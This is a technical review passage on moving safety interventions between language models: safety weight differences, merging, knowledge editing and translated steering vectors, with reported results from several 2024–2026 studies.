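The best evidence on moving safety itself comes from the narrower problem of restoring safety lost in fine-tuning. When a company fine-tunes a safe chat model for medicine or programming, the model becomes less safe, even if the new data are harmless. Adding a safety difference to its weights might repair it.

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, made an early proposal of this kind, called RESTA. Subtracting the base model from the chat model would have given a mixture of safety and general helpfulness. They therefore trained the chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to comply with 100 harmful questions and subtracted this unsafe copy from the original:

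Δ_safe = θ_chat − θ_unsafe

They added half of this difference (γ = 0.5) to five versions of the chat model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data: Chinese, Hindi or English instructions, code, or mathematics. GPT-4 judged the answers to 550 harmful questions. On average, full fine-tuning had raised the share of unsafe answers from 2.2% to 22.2%, and adding the safety difference lowered it to 4.7%. For versions fine-tuned with adapters, adding the difference lowered the share from 33.6% to 13.2%. Scores on the fine-tuning tasks dropped by an average of 0.5% of their previous values for the fully fine-tuned versions and 2.4% for those fine-tuned with adapters.

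The 100 questions used to derive the safety difference came from the same set of 550. Unsafe answers also became less frequent on three other sets of questions, so the result did not depend on that overlap. The effect varied somewhat with language. On a Vietnamese translation of the 550 questions, the average rate of unsafe answers from two of the fully fine-tuned models fell from 45.5% to 24.1%, still well above the original chat model's 10.2%.

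All of RESTA's targets were fine-tuned directly from the model that supplied the weight difference, and Bhardwaj and colleagues left transfer to other language models for future work.

*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) retested RESTA on public models that other developers had fine-tuned, and proposed a more elaborate version. Its version also trains a safe model on harmful answers and subtracts the result, but changes both the training and the addition steps.

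During training, EnchTable replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights:

f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ)ᵀ ∇f(x; θ)

In a linear model, the effects of separate weight changes add up, so a safety change learned in such a model should interfere less with changes made for other purposes.

Before adding the difference, EnchTable scales it. Let Δ_task be the change that fine-tuning made to the target. The overall scale is

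α = β ‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ_safe‖

where the double bars denote the size of a difference and β is 0.1 by default, so the scaled safety difference is a tenth of the size of the task difference. EnchTable then multiplies each layer's share by e^(−s), where s measures how much the main directions of the two differences overlap in that layer. Layers with more overlap receive less of the safety difference.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over four sets of harmful questions, and the average score on the task each model was fine-tuned for. The EnchTable figures are for the variant that changes only the attention layers, which Wu and colleagues tested on all five models.

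| Target model | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: RESTA | Unsafe: EnchTable | Task: before | Task: RESTA | Task: EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3, medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 32.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
| Mistral, code | 64.8 | 64.5 | 15.0 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 |

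RESTA worked well on some models, but it nearly tripled the medical model's unsafe answers and had almost no effect on the Mistral model. EnchTable reduced unsafe answers in all five models, but lowered scores on the three Llama tasks by 2 to 4 points. A variant that changed only the MLPs of the Llama models did even better, leaving at most 1.9% of answers unsafe and lowering scores by no more than 3 points.

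EnchTable needs a separate safety difference for each architecture, which must come from a safe model with that architecture. Wu and colleagues describe it as working across architectures, but only the method moved from Llama to Qwen and Mistral. The evidence for reusing a single difference comes from the three Llama 3 models, which other developers had trained for quite different purposes.

The recipe also needs tuning. The code model gave fewer unsafe answers as β rose to about 0.12 and more beyond that, and its unsafe rate was below that of the official Llama 3 chat model only for β between 0.10 and 0.14. Neither of EnchTable's additions achieved much alone. Without the scaling, 80.6% of the code model's answers remained unsafe, and without the linear approximation, 63.7% did. When an attacker misrepresented the purpose of a request, the repaired code and mathematics models still gave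 unsafe answers between 25% and 45% of the time. None of the eleven evaluation datasets measures over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from models refusing too much.

### Merging a safe model with a capable one

Merging takes a weighted average of two models' weights. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied it to models that accept images as well as text in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They first adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to images, using data from which they had removed unsafe examples. But the adapted model gave harmful answers to 54.4% of harmful text requests, up from 10.4% before adaptation, and to 96.2% of harmful requests that involved images.

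From this model they made two offspring, one trained on safety data and one on ordinary conversations about images. Merging these with weight α on the safe one gives

θ = α θ_safe + (1 − α) θ_chatty

Because both offspring share a parent, θ_VL, this is the same as adding a scaled-down version of each one's weight difference to the parent:

θ = θ_VL + α Δ_safe + (1 − α) Δ_chatty

The best balance came at α = 0.4, where the merged model had 40% of the safety difference. It gave harmful answers to about 0.5% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7% for the safe model, which had the full difference, and 71.1% for the conversational model. Its average accuracy on three image-understanding tests was 61.7%, between the safe model's 42.3% and the conversational model's 64.4%.

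Merging recovered accuracy mostly on one test, MME, so the average gain makes the improvement look more general than it was. Safety training had reduced the MME score from 61.2% to 2.0%, while the other two scores fell by only 3 to 5 points. Lee and colleagues also chose α by its average result on these same safety and accuracy tests. That average left out over-refusal, even though the safe offspring refused 73.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

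Merging the safe derived model with a less closely related one, an image model built from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 2, preserved helpfulness but reduced safety somewhat. Adding that image model to the already merged model gave the best combined score, but again reduced safety. Linear averaging worked slightly better overall than two more complex merging rules, so the choice of models seems to have mattered more than the merging rule in this setting.

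### Is safety a separate part of the weights?

These methods would be easier to trust if safety occupied its own directions in the space of possible weight changes, because a developer could then move or protect those directions without changing anything else. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters and found none.

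The researchers first computed the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its base. A singular value decomposition splits this difference into directions ranked by size, and the k largest span a candidate "safety subspace". If the columns of U_k are these directions, the matrix P = U_k U_kᵀ keeps the part of any other weight change inside the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two, and used these matrices to filter the resulting weight changes.

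Keeping only the part of a weight change inside the subspace preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large part in random directions. This was true both for mathematics training, where the part inside the subspace improved mathematics more, and for harmful training, where it made the model more harmful. The subspace seems to contain directions in which changes have a large effect whatever their purpose.

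Filtering the effects of mixed training data gave a similar result. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on a mixture with 20% harmful examples raised its mathematics accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Filtering out half of the directions left accuracy at 0.75 and harmfulness at 1.60. The filter therefore removed about 86% of the accuracy gain and 55% of the increase in harmfulness.

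The researchers also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap. Harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should have overlapped most with alignment training, because both would act mainly within that subspace, in opposite ways. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts also overlapped no more consistently with each other than with activations from harmless prompts.

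This evidence covers only the largest directions, so a small direction specific to safety could still exist, and a ranking by size would miss it. The evidence is also compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that simple classifiers can detect harmful requests in a model's activations, because two sets of activations can share their main directions and still differ consistently along a minor one. The weight experiments also tested only one useful skill, mathematics.

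The result casts doubt most directly on defences that project a weight change onto a supposed safety subspace, or remove the part that conflicts with it. SafeLoRA, one such method, gave inconsistent results in tests by Wu and colleagues. On the Llama 3 mathematics model, it reduced task accuracy from 59.7% to 3.0% and raised unsafe answers from 47.1% to 57.6%. But on a Llama 3 chat model fine-tuned with an adapter, the setting it was designed for, it cut unsafe answers from 27.3% to 2.7% and lowered code performance by only 1.5 points. Projection can evidently work in some cases even if the subspace is not specific to safety.

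Shared directions between safety and skill would be less of a problem for RESTA, EnchTable and merging, because they add a whole weight difference and do not need its directions to be unique to safety. They do need its side effects to be small, and some side effects are likely if safety and skill share directions. Shared directions would also make EnchTable's stated aim of separating safety from other abilities harder to achieve, though they would not change its measured results. They may also help explain why EnchTable has to shrink its safety difference in layers where it overlaps with the task.

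### Editing a model with one example

Model editing makes a much smaller change. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced its best-known safety method, DINM. The paper also introduced SafeEdit, a benchmark that combines 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts, which are text written to trick a model into answering. Each example includes one safe and one unsafe response.

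DINM first chooses a layer. The software runs both responses through the model and compares the hidden states, the vectors that leave each layer. It selects the layer where they are furthest apart:

ℓ* = argmax_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

It then adjusts one weight matrix in that layer, the output matrix of the MLP, and freezes everything else. Over several steps, it minimises

L = −c log p_new(safe response | attack, S) + KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

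The first term makes the safe response more likely. The KL term, calculated on a harmless question, penalises changes to the model's ordinary answers, and c balances the two terms. S is a short instruction that the method appends to every user's request, telling the model to give a correct answer if the request is reasonable. DINM learns its change from the example, whereas some other methods write a ready-made steering direction into the weights.

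In the comparison below, the safety score is the average percentage of safe responses on two kinds of test: harmful questions without an attack prompt, and new questions with new attack prompts. The other score is accuracy on factual questions.

| Model and measure | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, safety | 65.9 | 81.3 | 84.2 | 92.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, facts | 55.2 | 54.6 | 50.1 | 51.6 |
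| Mistral-7B-v0.1, safety | 48.0 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 97.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, facts | 51.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 42.9 |

With a single example, DINM scored higher on safety than supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which both used a full training set. The comparison on Mistral is less convincing than it looks, because fine-tuning and DPO reduced the model's factual accuracy to 10% and 6%. This suggests that the training had damaged the model or taught it to refuse almost everything. Both methods might have compared better with DINM if they had been better tuned.

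DINM's added instruction, which is only a prompt, achieves about half of the method's total gain by itself. Averaged over five safety tests, Llama scored 43.7 originally, 64.8 with the instruction alone and 88.6 with the full method. Mistral scored 46.1, 71.6 and 96.6. The weight edit also has a substantial effect, since without the instruction Llama still scored 81.7 and Mistral 80.3. Editing a random layer instead of the chosen one lowered the full method's scores to 80.3 for Llama and 67.9 for Mistral.

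Wang, Zhang and colleagues report two side effects that matter for judging these scores. Edited models sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court, by apologizing for having no opinions. The models also tended to repeat themselves.

### When repetition counts as safety

Repetitive output can inflate safety scores. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied DINM to six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With ten editing steps and a fairly high learning rate, unsafe responses to 50 test attacks almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repeated text. One reply was the word "Car" over and over, and safety classifiers typically rate such replies as safe.

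The researchers call this pseudo-detoxification. To detect it, they added a program that flags replies dominated by one token, repeated phrases or a loop at the end. They then counted unsafe and repetitive replies together as failures. Larger learning rates and more editing steps generally produced fewer unsafe replies but more repetition, so a developer who tuned the edit using only the safety classifier would tend to choose settings that break the model. Qwen2-7B was the exception, becoming safer under DINM without noticeable repetition.

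The program detects only extreme repetition, so it doesn't count subtler damage. Human annotators agreed with the safety classifier on at least 95% of replies, but they checked only replies from Qwen2-7B, the model with the least repetition. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is accurate on damaged output.

Several edits to one model can also interfere with each other. Dong and colleagues edited each model ten times in sequence, once for each of ten harmful requests, and tested it on all ten requests after every edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became highly repetitive, and Ministral-8B gave more unsafe replies as the edits accumulated. Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. The test used one random order, so another might have gone better, but a method for routine use should not depend on the order of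 the edits.

The results also varied by language. On 100 attacks in English, DINM reduced Qwen2-7B's unsafe replies from 84 to 7. Editing and testing in Chinese reduced them from 86 to 5, and an edit made in English left only 3 unsafe replies to the Chinese attacks. In most of the other models, English edits had much less effect on attacks in other languages. Editing in those languages was often weak too, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and it sometimes made a model less safe. A simpler editing method, FT-M, did worse even on Qwen2-7B, where 82 of the 100 Chinese attacks still succeeded after an edit in Chinese.

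### Moving an edit or repeating it

In both papers, the researchers edited each model separately. They reused the example, the added instruction and the procedure, but the software found a new layer and calculated new weights each time. The method's success on several models therefore doesn't show that the edit itself is portable.

Dong and colleagues also had to tune the settings for each model, choosing the learning rate and number of steps by counting failures. DINM worked best with 2 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 on Mistral-7B, and with 13 steps at 0.0005 on Qwen2-7B. Settings close to Qwen2-7B's had reduced Mistral-7B's output to repetition. Even the tuned settings gave noticeably different results on a new set of English attacks, so a developer has to test them on examples not used in tuning.

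Moving an edit itself would involve subtracting the original matrix from the edited one and adding the difference to the same matrix in another model. Although this difference covers only one layer, it has the same requirements as other weight differences. The shapes must match, the units must be in the same order and the two models must still be close together. A company with several fine-tuned versions of one base model could try this in seconds, although later fine-tuning might undo the edit. For an unrelated model, it is more realistic to repeat the procedure, which requires carrying over only one example. Most of the work is tuning the edit and checking that the model still writes sensible replies.

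## Do steering vectors work in another model?

A steering vector often works in another model after translation, though it usually has less effect than one built in the target model. Unlike the weight differences in the previous section, translation can work between models of different sizes and even different families. It requires access to the activations of both models, but no harmful examples from the target.

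### Building the vector

The usual recipe starts with two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The software runs both sets through the model and records the activations at one layer, normally at the last token of each request. If μ is the average over the harmful requests and ν is the average over the harmless ones, the steering vector is

v = μ − ν

Averaging removes most of what varies from one request to the next, and subtracting removes what the two sets have in common, such as being in English. Any other difference between the sets stays in the vector, so if the harmful requests are longer, v will partly encode length.

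To steer the model, the software replaces the layer's output h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose a toy model has only two activations at this layer, with an average of (3, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then v is (2, 1). If a cleverly disguised version of the pipe-bomb question produces (1, 1), adding v at full strength gives (3, 2), and the later layers treat the question as harmful. But the question about killing a Python process gets the same push, so a strong vector can easily cause over-refusal.

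Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, built vectors from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They chose the layer whose vector produced the most refusals of harmful requests while barely changing the model's predictions on harmless ones (a KL divergence of at most 0.1). A single pair can work almost as well. In Qwen2.5-3B, a vector from one pair raised refusal of 550 harmful requests from 89.8% to 99.1%, compared with 99.5% for 50 pairs.

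If a model already refuses most harmful requests, building a new vector takes so little data that there may be no reason to import one. Importing is more attractive when the target rarely refuses, because its own activations may contain little refusal to extract. Abu Shairah and colleagues had to give the Dolphin models, whose developers fine-tuned them to ignore safety, a system prompt with instructions to refuse before they could extract a useful vector. For a Dolphin model based on Qwen2.5-3B, a vector extracted with the prompt raised refusal from 50.0% to 86.0% in a test without the prompt. A vector extracted without the prompt lowered refusal to 33.6%.

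### Translating it

The toy vector (2, 1) has only two entries, so it cannot be added to the activations of a model with three per layer. Even when unrelated networks have the same width, their coordinates do not match.

Copying a steering vector between models fine-tuned from the same base can work because they inherit its activation space, but much of the effect may still be lost. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve reasoning in one model and copied them to related models of the same shape. In one Qwen2.5 base model, vectors from the related instruction-tuned and mathematical models produced 38% and 32%, respectively, of the gain from the base model's own vectors.

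For less closely related models, researchers run the same neutral texts through both and fit an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text. M has one column per source activation and one row per target activation. Fitting M and b minimises the squared prediction error, usually with a penalty on large entries in M (ridge regression) so that the map does not fit noise. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts made from 6,400 encyclopaedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. The texts had no labels for the concepts the researchers later moved.

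The offset matters for translating an activation but not for translating a steering vector. A steering vector is the difference between two average activations, and the offset is the same for both:

(Mμ_A + b) − (Mν_A + b) = M(μ_A − ν_A) = M v_A

In the toy example, three neutral sentences are enough to fit the map:

| | Source activations | Target activations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | (0, 0) | (5, 0, −3) |
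| Sentence 2 | (1, 0) | (5, 2, −2) |
| Sentence 3 | (0, 1) | (6, 0, −4) |

The first sentence gives the offset, b = (5, 0, −3). Raising the source's first activation by 1 changes the target's activations by (0, 2, 1), and raising the second by 1 changes them by (1, 0, −1). These two changes are the columns of M. The translated vector is therefore

M v_A = 2 × (0, 2, 1) + 1 × (1, 0, −1) = (1, 4, 1)

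Adding the offset by mistake would give (6, 4, −2). This vector points largely towards where the target model's activations lie on any text, so it would steer poorly towards refusal.

The map preserves direction better than length, so the strength has to be set again. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, estimate a suitable length from harmless texts alone:

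v_B = β ‖v_A‖ · M v_A / ‖M v_A‖

where β is the median size of the target's activations divided by that of the source's, after subtracting each model's average. They translated a safety vector from three language models into four image generators and a video generator. The translated vectors reduced unsafe output about as much as vectors built in the generators from unsafe examples. Moving from text to images sounds like a bigger jump than it was, because each image generator has a text encoder that reads the prompt, and two of the four use a Qwen language model for this.

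### Why a simple map might exist

A matrix is not guaranteed to translate between two networks. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data, a single affine map approximately relates some layer in one model to some layer in the other for every input of the kind the models trained on.

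Their argument assumes that similar training data lead both models to learn the same large set of features, such as "this is about dogs" or "this is a request". Let u(x) be a long vector that combines all the features active in a text x. Each model has room for only a compressed version of it:

h_A = P_Aᵀ u(x) + b_A
h_B = P_Bᵀ u(x) + b_B

To get from A to B, the map first undoes A's compression as well as it can, and then applies B's:

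M = P_Bᵀ (P_Aᵀ)⁺

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none.

This method is limited because compression discards information that the pseudo-inverse cannot restore. If the source model has 2,000 activations per layer and the target has 4,000, the translated vectors can cover at most a 2,000-dimensional part of the target's space. If only the larger model has a direction that separates a chemist's question about a poison from a poisoner's, vectors translated from the smaller model cannot use it.

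Bello and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B, two sizes of Google's open model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, each with its own direction. A linear transformation of one model's feature directions approximated the other's better than it approximated random matrices of the same size. They also translated steering vectors from the small model to the large one. In one example, the large model had to continue a sentence about people who love to spread confusion. It wrote about a new religion without steering, but about a dog-catcher, fleas and a puppy's obedience trial when steered with a translated "dogs" vector.

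Bello and colleagues conclude that affine maps can preserve steering, and the example supports this for steering that changes the topic. Steering for safety is harder, because the vector should change responses to harmful requests without affecting other responses. The two Gemma models also come from one family, and the hypothesis does not guarantee the same result for models with different tokenizers and training data.

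### Matching models by their vocabulary or by anchor texts

A map can also be fitted without running any text through the models. The last step of a language model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token, called its unembedding. Models in one family usually share a vocabulary, so each token's unembedding in one model can be paired with its unembedding in the other. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes a method named EMB2EMB, which samples 100,000 tokens, uses least squares to fit a matrix from one model's unembeddings to the other's, and multiplies the steering vector by that matrix.

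The method relies on tokens having a similar arrangement in both models. To check this, the researchers measured the similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low within Gemma 2. Some larger Llama 3 models read tokens using a set of vectors separate from the unembeddings. Those vectors did not match between models, so the method uses the unembeddings.

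Vectors translated this way from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models steered the 8-billion-parameter model. They covered seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and acceptance of correction. The test gave the model questions with two possible answers and measured how steering changed the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. A model that picks the refusing answer on this test might still comply with a harmful request. The method also assumes that a map fitted on vectors from the end of the network remains valid in the middle, where steering takes place.

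Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use texts as common landmarks, so the models can have different vocabularies. They run 300 short prompts, the anchors, through each model, subtract the average activation, and scale each result to length 1. Stacking these as the rows of a matrix gives Â_A for the source and Â_B for the target. The source's refusal vector then becomes a list of 300 numbers, each recording how far the vector points towards one anchor:

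c = Â_A v_A / ‖v_A‖

Lists from different models can be averaged, because they refer to the same anchors. To reconstruct a vector in the target, the method adds up the target's anchor activations, weighted by the list:

v_B = Â_Bᵀ c

This is closely related to the affine map. With one source model, and ignoring overall length, the two methods give

anchors: v_B = Â_Bᵀ Â_A v_A
ridge regression: v_B = Â_Bᵀ Â_A (Â_Aᵀ Â_A + λI)⁻¹ v_A

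where λ is the ridge penalty and I is the identity matrix. The extra factor in the second line corrects for the fact that activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Without it, the reconstructed vector leans towards the directions in which the anchor texts differ most, whether or not they have much to do with refusal. But 300 texts are too few to estimate this correction well in a space with thousands of dimensions. Leaving it out is equivalent to setting a very large penalty, which is a reasonable choice with so few texts. With thousands of texts, regression makes better use of the data.

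Kim and Han compared vectors for ten concepts across five model families. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Between Gemma and the other four, the average was only 0.19, even though the researchers chose the layer in each model that maximised this similarity. Because of that choice, 0.79 probably overstates the match at an arbitrary layer.

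Kim and Han report that the reconstructed vectors raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points on test sets other than the one used to build them. Higher refusal rates make a model safer only to the extent that the extra refusals are of harmful requests.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) tested a more restrictive map, which can rotate or reflect a vector but not stretch it. Vectors translated into a Llama model scored 5.6 points lower than the model's own vectors on the study's measure of steering faithfulness, averaged across layers. So even a map this restrictive can preserve much of a vector's effect.

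### Writing the vector into the weights

Steering requires software that changes the activations as the model runs. Abu Shairah and colleagues avoid this with ROSI (rank-one safety injection), which builds the safety vector into the weights. It changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the safety vector scaled to length 1, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that whatever input x it receives, its output lies along the single direction ŝ:

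W′x = Wx + α (w̄ᵀx) ŝ

The number w̄ᵀx is the average of the entries in Wx, so the size of the push depends on the input. With α = 0.1, an original output of (3, 3) has an average of 3 and is pushed 0.3 towards safety, while an output of (−4, 2) has an average of −1 and is pushed 0.1 away from safety. Ordinary steering adds the same vector each time, which ROSI only approximates. Abu Shairah and colleagues justify the formula by its effect on an average input.

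Steering worked well when each model used its own vector. Refusal of harmful requests rose by between 0.2 and 18.2 points in all nine safety-trained models tested. Most still answered nearly all harmless requests, although the share answered by the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

They also swapped vectors between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The two models have activations of the same width, so the vectors could be copied without a map. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three sets of prompts. The last column shows the result of applying the retention formula to the drops in these percentages.

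| Target and attack set | Original | Own vector | Other model's vector | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, DAN | 32.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 14B, HarmBench | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 | 1.25 |
| 32B, DAN | 42.0 | 21.7 | 28.7 | 0.66 |
| 32B, HarmBench | 18.4 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 0.95 |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 83.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 | 0.60 |

The larger model's vector worked at least as well in the smaller model as the smaller model's own vector did, but using the smaller model's vector in the larger model lost up to 40% of the effect. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most about 2 points.

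Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a clearer representation of safety. But the choice of target model mattered more than the choice of vector. On WildJailbreak, both vectors cut successful attacks on the 14B model by at least 37 points, but neither cut them by more than 11 points on the 32B model. The 14B model may be easier to push towards refusal.

Copying worked, which is surprising because separately trained networks should have unrelated coordinates. The two Qwen models may share more than their width, such as how they were trained. Or writing almost any direction into all those matrices may disrupt the attacks. The comparison did not include a random vector of the same strength, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. It also did not include refusal rates on harmless requests for the models with swapped vectors. The result shows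 that a copied vector can make a model more resistant to attack, but it is weak evidence that the two models represent safety in the same direction.

### Reducing unsafe actions in larger models

A model that uses tools can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) therefore counted tool calls, the commands a model sends to software, for example to reject a job applicant. They classified a call as unsafe if it was valid, would change something in the outside world and advanced a harmful request, regardless of the accompanying text.

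They built their vector from behaviour instead of from two sets of requests. The source model answered each harmful request four times, and z was the share of those answers that contained an unsafe call. The vector is a weighted sum of the activations h:

d = (1/n) Σ (z − z̄) h

where z̄ is the average share over all n requests. If z̄ is 0.25, a request that led to unsafe calls half of the time gets a weight of +0.25, and one that never did gets −0.25. The vector therefore points towards unsafe action, and subtracting it should suppress such calls. The researchers calculated this sum in each of five languages and added the results together.

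The software built the map to the larger model using only harmless tool-use requests. It reduced each model's activations to the 256 directions with the most variation, fitted a ridge regression between the two reduced sets, and expanded the result to the target's full width. It dropped the offset, as in the toy example.

| Source | Target | Change in unsafe calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | Ministral-3-14B | −7.65 points |
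| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | −35.15 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | No suppression tested |

The figures for Ministral and Llama come from 800 answers per condition, covering 40 scenarios in five languages. The system prompt contained no instruction to refuse. The researchers chose no steering strength for Qwen because it made no state-changing calls in the 340 answers they used for tuning. Since there were no calls to suppress, the experiment could not test whether a suppressing vector would transfer to Qwen.

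Random vectors at the same layer and strength changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 points in the larger models, so the reductions in Ministral and Llama were not just a result of disturbing the network. Strengths that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than 5 points during tuning were ruled out, and the largest loss from any intervention in the final test was 2.84 points. The accuracy test was only in English, so it could have missed damage in the other languages.

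In the Llama test, unsafe calls fell under every model judge's scoring, but the reduction ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points depending on the judge. Claude's and Grok's labels differed on 58.93% of the 952 candidate calls that both examined, and no human checked the labels.

Bonás and colleagues still had to choose a layer and a strength for each larger model when they used translated vectors, and the strength depended on how that model behaved on test scenarios. The translated vectors had no consistent advantage over vectors built directly in the larger models.

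### Detecting a concept and changing it

Much of the evidence that models share concepts comes from probes, which detect a concept without changing it. A probe w produces a score, wᵀh, that should be higher when the concept is present. Moving a probe requires the map in the opposite direction. If N translates the target's activations into the source's, then

wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(N h_B + constant) = (Nᵀw)ᵀ h_B + constant

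The moved probe is therefore Nᵀw, while a moved steering vector is Mv. Using the same formula for both would generally be wrong.

Kim and Han trained detection probes on four model families and used the anchor texts to apply them to the fifth. The transferred refusal probe scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one between 93% and 97% of the time in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 80% of the time in Gemma.

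Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on six source-target pairings, which gave 12 comparisons. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On the scale that does not compress high probe scores, probes transferred better in 9 of the 12.

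The researchers decided before the experiment to count retention of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and anything below 0.5 as weak. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because steering retention fell between the two thresholds. One showed strong sharing for the probe alone. The other two, both sentiment vectors moved into Qwen, showed strong sharing for both probes and steering. The 12 comparisons draw on the same three models, so their results are not independent. The gap between probes and steering is best read as a tendency in these models.

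Part of the gap may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map fitted on more relevant text might preserve more of the steering effect. For a safety intervention, that text could be harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about household chemicals.

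The best directions for detection and steering can also differ within a single model. A good probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely for unrelated reasons, while the best steering direction is usually closer to the plain difference between average activations. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with that difference when both disturbed neutral text equally. A direction's success at detection in a new model is therefore poor evidence that it will steer that model.

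The same study also tested admitting ignorance instead of guessing at a factual question, a behaviour closer to refusal. Moved probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance performance on this concept. On questions the model was unsure about, moved steering vectors increased "I don't know" answers by 30–79% as much as the target's own vector did. If refusal vectors behave similarly, a developer could expect a useful but unpredictable share of the effect.

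### What counts as a successful transfer?

The broadest test of different model pairs is *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (Agarwal, 2026), which moved vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports that the transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own vectors and 65.7% without steering. A win rate measures how often an effect occurred, but not how large it was.

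Retention here would be (71.0 − 65.7) / (68.0 − 65.7), or 2.3, but this ratio means almost nothing because the native vectors improved on no steering by only 2.3 points. The transferred vectors' advantage over the native ones was not statistically significant either (p = 0.14).

The 71.0% also comes from choosing the best strength for each pair of models, and Pinto points out that picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. If steering had no effect and each pair had four usable strengths whose scores varied independently with a standard error of 5 points, the best of the four would still average about 5 points above the true rate, roughly the gap between 65.7% and 71.0%. The real standard errors are unpublished, so selection may account for more or less than this. At a fixed strength, the average change was −0.004, or practically zero. The study therefore does not establish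 that the vectors transferred. Since the native vectors hardly worked in the same test, it does not establish that transfer failed either.

Choosing a single strength in advance avoids the selection problem, but that strength may be too low to show what a vector can do. Pinto tested the same vectors in the same models in two settings, ordinary chat and a tool-using agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, a refusal vector reached half of its full effect at a strength of about 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent. Its effect in the agent was only 0.07 times its effect in chat at one strength, but 1.11 times at the highest. The vector could therefore have as much effect in the agent as in chat, but only at a higher strength. If a vector moved between models behaves the same way, a test at one low strength would wrongly suggest that it had failed.

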